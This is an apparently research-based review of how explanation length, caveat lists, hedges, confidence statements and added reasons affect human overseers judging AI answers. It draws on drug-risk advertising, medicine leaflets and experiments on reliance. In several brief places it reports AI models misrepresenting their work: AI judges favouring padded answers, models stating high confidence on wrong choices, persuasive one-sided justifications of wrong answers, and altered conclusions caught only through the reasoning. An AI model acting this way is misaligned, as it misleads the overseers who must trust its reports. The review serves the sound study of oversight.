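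Testing the effect of length alone requires adding words without adding content. Steyvers and colleagues cite work on academic peer review by Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in which readers found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the information was the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used a similar design to test language models that grade other models' answers. It paired 50 answers with longer versions that contained no new facts, and three of the AI judges preferred the padded versions. The same three chose a complete answer over a truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, so they preferred padding even though they could recognise missing content. AI judges are not people, but the same pairing would suit an experiment on human overseers if some of the answers were wrong. As a first step, Friedman and colleagues propose writing the same content in 50, 100 and 150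 words.

### Do longer answers deserve more trust?

Trusting longer answers would make sense if they were more often right. In *Legal Research Bench*, models that wrote more tended to score higher (a rank correlation of about 0.7), probably because more capable models happen to write more. Long answers don't seem necessary for a high score, since GPT-5.5 came second with answers of only about 990 words.

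An overseer usually works with one system, so she needs to know whether that system's longer answers are better than its shorter ones. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) examined this for the reasoning that models write before they answer. Among attempts that followed the same plan, length was almost no help in predicting which were correct. Without that control, one model's longer attempts were more often wrong, because it wrote more on hard problems.

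Longer texts also give a model more chances to make a mistake. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) asked a model for biographies of different lengths and checked the facts in them. The share that were correct fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, the longer biography contains almost nine times as many false statements. A reader who needs every statement to be true is therefore mistaken if she becomes more confident as the text gets longer.

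### Long lists of drug risks

Regulators of drug advertising have argued for years about how much to tell people. In the United States, a television advertisement for a prescription drug must state the drug's major side effects and the conditions that rule out taking it. In its notice *Content of Risk Information in the Major Statement* (2017), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported that some people thought these statements were so long that viewers understood less, overlooked the important risks or stopped taking their medicine out of fear. Others thought the statements left out too much.

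The FDA was considering a shorter list, limited to risks that are life-threatening, otherwise serious (such as those leading to hospital treatment or lasting disability) or actionable. An actionable risk is one that patients can recognise and act on, for example by getting help if their face swells. A closing sentence would tell viewers that the drug has other risks.

Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018), in *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*, tested this idea on 1,500 people, 500 each with depression, insomnia or high cholesterol. Everyone saw an advertisement for a drug for their own condition, with the full or the shortened list, and with or without the closing sentence. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info*, gives the details of the cuts and their effects:

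| Condition | Risks in full list | Risks in short list | What improved with the short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 17 | 8 | Recall and recognition of serious and actionable risks, recognition of benefits |
| Insomnia | 11 | 6 | Recall and recognition of serious and actionable risks, recognition of benefits |
| High cholesterol | 6 | 4 | Recall of serious and actionable risks |

The smallest cut to the list brought the fewest improvements. That fits the idea that long lists overload memory, but the drugs and the patients also differed. Only people in the depression group judged the severity of the risks differently depending on the length of the list.

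Public Citizen (2018), a consumer advocacy group, objected that the study lacked a like-for-like comparison, that it presented the risks only in sound, although sound and text together work better, and that the differences were "exceedingly small". It wanted advertisements to keep all the important risks and make the serious ones more prominent. *TV Drug Ads* (2017), in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that viewers who got the shorter list said they did not have enough information. They remembered more of what mattered but felt less well informed, so asking readers whether they have enough information is a poor way to choose a length.

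### How minor points dilute serious ones

A long list can also change how bad the risks seem, even to people who remember them. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, ran six experiments with 3,059 people. In the first, 804 people listened to a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard all 78 seconds, and half heard a version without the three seconds that mention nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Those who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe. The same thing happened with other drugs and formats, on a scale from 1 to 7:

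| Drug and format | Severity rating, all side effects | Severity rating, major side effects only |
|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio | 5.43 | 5.62 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 4.09 | 4.41 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 5.33 | 5.74 |
| Concerta, advertisement text | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| Xylopinol (fictional), short description | 5.52 | 5.85 |

Pooled across the experiments, the difference was small but consistent, at 0.285 standard deviations. It is also irrational, because a drug that causes liver damage and headaches is worse than one that causes only liver damage. Sivanathan and Kakkar attribute this to people averaging the items in a list instead of adding them. If someone scores each of four major side effects at 6 and each of two minor ones at 2, including the minor ones lowers the average from 6 to about 4.7.

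Inattention does not explain the result. People who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement recalled more of the major side effects than people who heard only the major ones (3.18 against 2.78), yet judged them less severe. Recalling more of the major side effects went with higher severity ratings among people who heard only those, but made no significant difference among people who heard the full list.

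The paper also claims that listing minor side effects makes a drug more attractive, but the support for this is weaker. In the experiments on Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol, attractiveness ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The claim rests on a statistical analysis that links the longer list to lower perceived severity, and lower perceived severity to greater attraction. The experimenters did not manipulate severity separately.

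In AI explanations, dilution is most worrying in lists of caveats. Suppose a model recommends a loan but adds that it could not verify the applicant's income. If it also mentions a missing middle name and an old telephone number, a loan officer who averages the caveats will find them less serious overall. Averaging should also cause weak supporting reasons to lower confidence in an answer, but in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised it. Perhaps readers could not assess the models' additional reasons and thought they were as strong as the first ones. If so, added reasons and added caveats would both make an overseer more likely to accept the answer. An experiment could test this by varying the strength of the added points.

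### Length as a cue, and fatigue

Steyvers and colleagues think their readers processed the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. Their results fit this account, but they would also fit readers who studied every reason and found bad ones as persuasive as good ones. The peer-review finding is better evidence that length itself acts as a cue, because the information there stayed the same. A designer can remove the effect by cutting padding if length is the cue, but a concise explanation will still mislead people if they are persuaded by the bad reasons in it.

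Readers who tire or skim would instead spend less time on each point and remember less. The FDA looked for this using printed advertisements for two fictitious drugs, one for overactive bladder and one for rheumatoid arthritis. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, according to Pink Sheet. The FDA's *Completed Research Projects* reports that people spent more time on advertisements with a long risk section or an additional page of risks, and in some cases recalled more risks. Having both did not change attention or memory. So people did not give up on the longer text, at least when they had one advertisement to read.

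Spoken warnings, like spoken jury instructions, are harder to follow than written ones. In another FDA study, people remembered fewer of the risks in television advertisements when the spoken statement was faster or more complex. This may partly explain why shorter lists helped viewers in the study by Betts and colleagues. No one has tested how well an overseer judges AI explanations after reading dozens of long ones in a day. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that length was tied to reading time in their experiment, so they could not tell whether the amount of information or tiredness affected people's judgement.

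### What to cut

Cutting every explanation to a sentence would probably make overseers less willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, but no better at telling which are right. That would help only where they trust the system too much. Repeated text is the safest to remove. In the FDA's print study, the long risk section and the additional page served much the same purpose, so either could be removed with little loss.

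Minor points are harder to cut, because some readers may need them. Sivanathan and Kakkar found a way to keep them. In the Xylopinol experiment, a third group saw all the side effects, with the major ones in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. This group's average severity rating was 5.84, almost the same as the 5.85 from people who saw only the major ones. The emphasis removed the dilution without removing any information. But this works only if the writer knows which points are major, and a model that misjudges its own answer may put a trivial caveat in bold and leave a critical one in ordinary type.

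Another common solution is to move the details behind a link. The FDA tested this in four studies of very short online drug advertisements. Few people clicked the link when they first saw the advertisement, and they were more likely to recognise a serious risk if it was in the advertisement itself. But when the researchers directed people's attention to the advertisement, seeing one serious risk there could make them less likely to click for the rest. A partial list can look complete, and physicians whom the FDA interviewed about drug labels raised a similar concern, that readers might mistake a long list of examples of interacting drugs for a full list. Telling readers that something is missing helps to some extent. In the study by Betts and colleagues, 63% to 70% of people recognised the sentence about other risks, after correction for response bias.

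Cutting an explanation does harm when it removes something the reader needs for the decision. The people who caught GPT-5's altered conclusions did so by seeing that the reasoning contradicted them, which they couldn't have done with only a yes or no. What can be cut also depends on the decision. In the earlier loan example, an auditor predicting the model's other decisions needs to know the debt limit, but someone editing the explanation for the loan officer might well cut it. This is one reason the proportion of supplementary material, which Baguley and colleagues used to assess jury instructions, is a more useful measure than a word limit.

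## How hedges and stated confidence are read

A hedge is a word or phrase that expresses uncertainty, such as "may" or "I am not sure". Hedges are short, but an editor trimming an explanation may well cut them first. Cutting them harms an overseer's judgement only if they appeared more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

### What a hedge has to do

Suppose readers accept 80% of a model's unhedged right answers and 50% of its unhedged wrong ones. Suppose also that a hedge weakens a reader's impression that an answer is right by one standard deviation, whether the answer is right or wrong. Under signal detection theory, readers would then accept 44% of hedged right answers and 16% of hedged wrong ones. The table shows the results for 100 right and 100 wrong answers when the model hedges none of them, and when it hedges 100 of the 200, chosen in different ways.

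| Answers with a hedge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 130 of 200 |
| A random half | 62 | 33 | 0.74 | +0.07 | 129 of 200 |
| 70 wrong, 30 right | 69 | 26 | 1.14 | +0.07 | 143 of 200 |
| All 100 wrong, no right | 80 | 16 | 1.84 | +0.08 | 164 of 200 |

Random hedges make readers more cautious but slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a right answer that happens to have a hedge looks worse than many wrong answers without one. Targeted hedges, which appear mainly on wrong answers, work much better. With 70 hedges on wrong answers and 30 on right ones, readers are as cautious overall as with random hedges but make 14 more correct decisions.

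Acceptance rates alone can make a hedge look better than it is. If readers accept 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a hedge makes them half a standard deviation more cautious about every answer, the rates fall to 87% and 40%. Acceptance drops by 20 points for wrong answers and only 8 for right ones, but d′, which measures how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, is unchanged. Acceptance of right answers falls less only because it started near 100%.

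The example assumes that everyone reads a hedge in the same way. Research on medicine leaflets and climate reports suggests that they don't.

### Uncertainty words on leaflets and in climate reports

In 1998, the European Commission proposed fixed meanings for the words that describe side effects in medicine leaflets. A "common" side effect affects between 1% and 10% of the people who take the medicine, and a "rare" one between 0.01% and 0.1%. Readers guess far higher than this. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial of 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that constipation was a "common" side effect put its likelihood at 34.2% on average, while those who read the actual figure, 2.5%, put it at 8.1%. For pancreatitis, the average estimate was 18.0% from the word "rare" and 2.1% from the actual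 figure, 0.04%.

Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten such trials and found the same pattern for every word they could test:

| Word | Official meaning | How much higher estimates were from the word than from a number |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 percentage points |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 35 percentage points |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 11 percentage points |
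| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10 percentage points |

*Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002), which reported four early studies with more than 750 people, called this a "gross overestimation of risk". The official scale doesn't match ordinary usage. When *Risk communication in clinical trials* asked people which official word described a frequency of 1 in 200, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose "uncommon", the official answer. Readers also have trouble telling neighbouring words apart. Yang and colleagues describe a survey of 1,003 adults in England in which 84% thought a "very common" mild side effect would affect more than 1 in 10 people, and 81% thought the same of a "common" one.

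Choosing different words may not help, because English may have no everyday word for a risk of one in a thousand. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in general practice in which patients took even the phrases that suggested the lowest frequencies, "rarely" and "almost never", to mean 7.5% and 9.9%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "very likely" in its reports for a probability above 90%. Members of the public take the phrase to mean 62% on average, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, and found that lay readers generally interpret the panel's phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than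 the panel intends.

Readers take words for small probabilities to mean larger ones, and words for large probabilities to mean smaller ones. If they read a model's hedges the same way, their calibration will suffer, but their discrimination need not. A reader who takes "almost certain" to mean 65% and "possibly" to mean 50% is still more confident in the first answer, and AUC depends only on that order. Disagreement between readers is harder to deal with. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". Two auditors could therefore both read the same hedged explanation reasonably and reach opposite decisions.

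Using numbers reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. In the medicine trials, people who saw a number still tended to overestimate the risk, and in the trials that reported it, only 9% to 50% of them gave the correct probability. But their estimates were much closer to the true risk than those of people who saw a word. They were also more satisfied with the information and more willing to take the medicine.

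Putting a word beside the number brings back some of the distortion. In a trial with 339 people that Yang and colleagues review, adding the official word to a numerical range raised estimates of how likely every side effect of a cancer drug was, four of them significantly. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a range beside each phrase, as in "Likely (65%–75%)", which seems to conflict with this finding. But the IPCC had been using words alone, so the advice was to add numbers, while the trial tested adding words to numbers. Both make sense if readers' estimates depend mostly on the number and the word pulls them away from it.

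### How readers respond to a model's hedges

People react strongly to the phrase that introduces an AI system's answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began in different ways:

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
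| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between "I'm not sure" and "I'm pretty sure" is far too large to be explained by chance in a sample of that size. "I'm not sure" was also the most frequent hedge in the chatbots' answers. If a model uses it to express mild doubt, readers will treat the answer almost as a refusal.

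The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited bilingual people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so a Japanese hedge may be a weaker sign of doubt.

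GPT-4o, one of the models in the study, also hedged more in Japanese, but that did not protect its readers. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong by the share of confident openings that people relied on, and got 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. This only roughly estimates how often people would accept a confident wrong answer, because the two shares come from different sets of questions. People never saw the answers themselves, so the experiment measured how ready they were to accept an answer, not how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. An organisation that tests its hedges in English should still not assume that a translation will work the same way.

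Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely even more on plain answers, such as "The answer is…", than on answers that express certainty. Leaving out a hedge therefore affects how much people rely on an answer.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of guidance for designers, suggests first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to stop people relying on AI too much. It draws on an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes/no questions about medicine. Everyone could search the internet. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong, adapted from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In another, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with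 a first-person hedge, and in the last, a randomly chosen half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like…".

First-person hedges raised the share of questions people answered correctly from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 68%, which was not a significant change. The acceptance rates below follow from the experiment's estimates of accuracy, since anyone who was wrong when the AI was right, or right when the AI was wrong, must have rejected its answer.

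| Group and answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 89% | 67% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 56% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 48% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 52% | 0.9 |

In both groups, a hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by more percentage points than acceptance of right ones. But d′ did not rise in the first-person group, and it fell in the impersonal group, so the hedges did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They were unlikely to, because they were placed at random.

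Yet people who saw first-person hedges were better at judging even the unhedged answers than people who saw no hedges. The hedges may have prompted them to check, since people in the first-person group searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The arithmetic at the start of this section leaves out this benefit because it covers only readers who rely on the explanation alone. The breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory. People without any AI did best, getting 74% of the questions right, and they nearly always searched for themselves.

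First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, whereas impersonal hedges did not. Microsoft warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with a system's actual users.

Mild hedges can make people trust a system more. Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025), in which 156 people played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with an AI assistant that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance, whether or not the assistant's advice was accurate. A developer who chose hedges to maximize users' trust would therefore make every answer sound moderately uncertain, regardless of how reliable each one was.

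### Warnings that never change

Many chatbots display a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" beneath every conversation. In the arithmetic above, this amounts to hedging all 200 answers. If the disclaimer had the full effect of a hedge, c would rise from −0.42 to +0.58 and d′ would stay at 0.84. The disclaimer might prompt some readers to check, but it cannot show which answers are wrong because it is the same for every answer.

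Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better. They showed 500 adults in the United States the same five conversations about health. The only warning 116 of them saw was the usual disclaimer at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models with an example. For some people, the cards covered risks specific to health, and some also read about how models produce their answers.

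The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific ones lowered it most. Explaining how models work made no significant difference. The cards also didn't make people more confident in deciding when to use AI. Average confidence was 3.85 among those who saw the cards and 3.97 among those who saw only the disclaimer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

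This kind of confidence is a feeling of understanding and may be a poor guide to how well people choose. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, the people who knew least about language models were the most confident. Participants did not have to judge right and wrong answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the cards improved anyone's decisions. It also had no group without a warning, so it cannot show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect.

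The cards reduced people's preference for AI over a search engine for answering medical questions or helping with an impairment, but not for providing company or advice on a healthy lifestyle. Warnings can therefore shift people away from some uses more than others, though a single blanket warning is unlikely to do so. This is little help to an overseer who has to accept or reject one answer after another within a single use.

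### Separating the description from the hedge

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compares hedges on wrong answers with hedges that a model placed according to its own uncertainty. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, must find it among 24 similar ones and place it. The person sees the finished pattern but not the AI's pieces or board. The AI's messages often just repeated the person's description. If someone asks for "the pink spiral piece" and the AI replies that it has placed the pink spiral piece, the person cannot tell whether the spiral on that piece is clockwise or counter-clockwise.

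The researchers showed these recordings to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who took the instructor's point of view. Each person saw one of five versions of the same events, in which only about 36% of the placements were right. After each of the AI's messages, participants estimated how likely the AI was to have chosen the right piece and rated how confident it sounded. They then decided whether to accept the placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from each group's average acceptance rates.

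| Version | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | d′ | c | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.02 | −0.79 | 86 |
| Added description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 0.61 | −0.49 | 86 |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong placements only | 74% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.14 | 59 |
| Description, plus hedges placed by the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 | 57 |
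| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 0.90 | +0.07 | 83 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right placements from wrong ones at all. Their likelihood ratings had an AUC of 0.50.

Adding about five words that precisely described the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points without changing acceptance of right ones. The description gave people a fact to compare with their instruction. It did not work by making them more doubtful in general, since the AI sounded as confident as before.

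For the next version, the researchers looked up which placements were wrong and added hedges to about half of those. Acceptance of wrong placements fell by another 21 points, to 36%, while acceptance of right ones fell by only 5. Participants now judged the placements about as well as people who could see the board. The evidence for this second step is weaker than for the first, because the fall in acceptance of wrong placements was only just significant (p = 0.049) and the improvement in participants' likelihood ratings was not significant.

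A real system has no oracle, so the last set of hedges relied on the model's own uncertainty. In a separate request, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that each of the 24 pieces was the intended one, and calculated the entropy of its answer:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of piece i. The entropy is zero if one piece has all the probability and about 3.18 if all 24 are equally likely. The researchers added a hedge whenever the entropy was above 1.34, roughly its value when the probability is split evenly between four pieces.

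These hedges made the AI sound as doubtful as the oracle's hedges did, and made people about as cautious, but discrimination between right and wrong placements was far lower. The model had hedged 42 placements, and 29 of them (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the placements were wrong, so choosing which ones to hedge at random would have done nearly as well. Across the pool of placements the study drew from, the model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.5, which is chance level.

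The misplaced hedges seem to have misled people badly. When the model hedged a correct placement, acceptance fell to 49%, from 87% with the description alone. When it hedged a wrong one, acceptance fell only from 57% to 41%. When it didn't hedge a wrong one, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people who had seen hedges elsewhere took their absence as a good sign.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Their data clearly show that the model's hedges were worse than the oracle's, but not that they were worse than no hedges. The drop from 87% to 49% is based on 13 placements, and none of the differences between the model's hedges and the description alone was significant. Participants also watched recordings, so their choices had no consequences. The safest conclusion is that an explanation format is better with a precise statement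 of what the system did, even when nobody knows where to put the hedges.

### How well models know when they are wrong

Entropy is a slightly better guide to where hedges belong in newer models than in GPT-4.1. Poelitz and colleagues measured how well it separated wrong placements from right ones when the models worked from images of the pieces. The AUC was 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.60 for GPT-5 and 0.66 for GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026). If GPT-5.5 hedged whenever its entropy was above the median, it would hedge 68% of its wrong placements and 41% of its right ones. For the imaginary readers at the start of this section, hedges this accurate would raise d′ from 0.84 to 1.01 and add about eight correct decisions in 200, far fewer than an oracle's hedges would add.

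Some errors barely increase a model's stated uncertainty. When the instructions became vaguer, the models made more mistakes and reported more uncertainty. But when the researchers added pieces that closely resembled the right one, accuracy fell sharply while the reported uncertainty, measured as entropy, barely changed. The models often switched to a look-alike and were almost as sure of it as they had been of the right piece. An overseer therefore can't rely on a model to hedge when it has confused two similar things, such as two drugs with similar names or two clauses of a contract.

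Models also leave much of their uncertainty unstated unless somebody asks. In the puzzle, GPT-5.5 asked for clarification after 6% of instructions and GPT-5 after 17%, and generic hedges made up less than 1% of responses for every model. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They used a small model, trained on people's ratings of such phrases, to convert the wording of each answer into a confidence score, and counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence. They compared the models' normal wording with their wording when told to hedge if unsure, and with a numerical score the models gave on request. The table gives the AUC for each.

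| Model | Normal wording | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Newer models have since replaced all four, so the differences between the columns matter more than the exact figures. GPT-5's normal wording did not indicate whether it was right, but the confidence number it gave on request was fairly informative. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative when it was told to use them, but its confidence number was no better than chance. An organisation cannot know in advance which method suits its system, and the answer may change with a new version of the model.

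### Words or numbers for AI confidence

The medicine trials support using numbers, which readers interpret more accurately and consistently than words. Numbers also let a model express small differences, such as 70% versus 80%, that most readers would miss in a change from "probably" to "likely". In Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, explanations sounded surer as the model's internal probability rose, which suggests that words can convey some of this information too.

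A number has no advantage over a vague phrase if the number is wrong. GPT-4.1's internal probabilities for the pieces it chose averaged 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time. An overseer who saw "97% confident" on almost every placement would be worse off than one who saw a vague phrase, because a precise figure looks like a measurement.

Poelitz and colleagues corrected this overconfidence by rescaling the probabilities against known results. The average probability fell to 53%, and the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.16. Any organisation with a record of a system's right and wrong answers can do the same before it shows the figures to overseers. But rescaling did not make the probabilities better at separating right placements from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.64 before and 0.62 afterwards). An overseer with the corrected figures would know that the system was wrong about half the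 time, but would still need something like the description of the piece to tell which placements were wrong.

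## What added reasons, sources and background do to judgement

Models usually add far more to an answer than a five-word description of a puzzle piece, and readers can't check some of what they add.

Suppose a tenant asks a model whether her landlord's notice to leave is valid, and the model answers that it isn't. It could add any of the following:

- Reasons for the answer. The notice gave her 30 days, and the law requires 60.
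- Reasons on both sides. The notice was too short, but a shorter period may apply if she owes rent.
- A source or a passage from one, such as the section of the statute on notice periods.
- Text with no usable content. The answer follows from a careful review of the rules on tenancies.

A housing adviser checking the answer can look up the 60 days, ask about the rent or read the statute. The mention of a "careful review" sounds like a reason but gives her nothing to check. It is supplementary material, like the surplus text in jury instructions.

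### Reasons for an answer and reasons on both sides

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several of these additions on 125 high-school graduates. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, to problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough physics, chemistry and mathematics to follow an argument, but most could not solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

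Each of five groups had 25 people. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw up to 250 words arguing that the answer was correct, and the third saw up to 250 words for it and up to 250 against it. The fourth saw R1's reasoning trace (the raw text it generated before answering), and the fifth saw a summary of that trace. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided arguments. Its instructions for the one-sided version were to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

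The paper reports correct acceptance (under the name "recall") and the share of correct decisions (under "accuracy"). Because half the answers were wrong, false acceptance follows from these two:

false acceptance = 1 + correct acceptance − 2 × accuracy

For the answer-only group, this is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533, or 53%. The table gives the results for all five groups, with d′ and c calculated from the acceptance rates.

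| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasons for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasons on both sides | 68% | 47% | 60% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% | 0.58 | −0.42 |

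Another table in the paper gives false acceptance directly. Its figures differ from these by about a point, which does not change the order of the d′ values.

Palod and colleagues conclude that two-sided reasons were the only addition that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The d′ values do not support this, since every addition raised d′ and the reasoning trace raised it at least as much as the two-sided reasons did. They also write that only readers of two-sided reasons accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group. But by their direct figures, readers of the summary did too, accepting 66% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, compared with 60% and 54% for the answer-only group.

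One-sided reasons and the reasoning trace made people readier to accept any answer, while two-sided reasons left that readiness, measured by c, almost unchanged. If this result holds up, an organisation that worries more about accepting wrong answers than rejecting right ones would have grounds to prefer two-sided reasons.

Each d′ rests on only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the differences between them are uncertain. Even if every judgement counts as independent, the margin of error is about 0.36 either way. The gain from two-sided reasons over the answer alone is 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.85. Results from the paper's own statistical models, which allow for differences between people and between problems, are somewhat firmer. In those models, the answer-only group was significantly less accurate than the two-sided group (p = 0.032), and readers of one-sided reasons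 accepted significantly more wrong answers than readers of two-sided ones (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the 15 comparisons in that analysis. The odds of a correct judgement were practically identical for the reasoning trace and two-sided reasons (a ratio of 1.01).

The "false trust" in the paper's title is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, whereas false acceptance is the share of wrong answers that people accept. False trust was highest in the answer-only group, at 47%, and between 41% and 44% in the other four groups. This contradicts the paper's statement that reasoning traces and one-sided reasons increased false trust. Readers of one-sided reasons accepted more wrong answers than the answer-only group, but they also accepted so many more right ones that wrong answers made up a smaller share of what they accepted.

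False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong, false trust among the same readers of one-sided reasons would have been about 8%, but they would still have missed 58% of the errors. An overseer whose job is to catch errors should look at false acceptance, which is the share of errors missed.

### What an argument against the answer contains

Palod and colleagues print the reasons for and against R1's answer to one problem, an integral it solved correctly. The case against the answer lists mistakes somebody could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, but R1 had made none of them. A model can write such a list for any answer, so it works much like an untargeted hedge unless the reader can check whether the answer contains those mistakes.

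This may be why two-sided reasons did not help everyone. People who said they knew the answer immediately were right in 80% of their judgements when they saw the answer alone and in 62% when they saw reasons on both sides. Among people who thought they could solve the problem given more time, 47% of judgements were right with the answer alone and 64% with reasons on both sides. Some of these figures are based on few judgements, so the pattern is only suggestive. Invented objections may have unsettled people who already had good grounds for their view, while giving the others an idea of where to look.

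A designer who relied on readers' ratings would have chosen the one-sided reasons. Readers said that 83% of the one-sided reasons had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72% of the two-sided ones and 57% of the reasoning traces. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided reasons from only the question and R1's answer, so readers felt they understood a process that the text did not describe.

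People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found its reasoning trace helpful, and 36% of the time when they did not. Their judgements were right less often when they found the trace helpful (56%, compared with 67%). Cause and effect are hard to separate, because someone who has already decided that an answer is wrong may then rate its reasoning as unhelpful.

### Links to sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, cited in the discussion of length for its comparison of answers with and without explanations, also tested the effect of sources. Its 308 participants answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, with the help of a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without reasons, and with or without links to web pages. Each person saw all eight combinations. The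 table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta, with d′ and c calculated from those rates.

| Added to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Reasons | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Reasons and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked ones that most people had got wrong in a pilot, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

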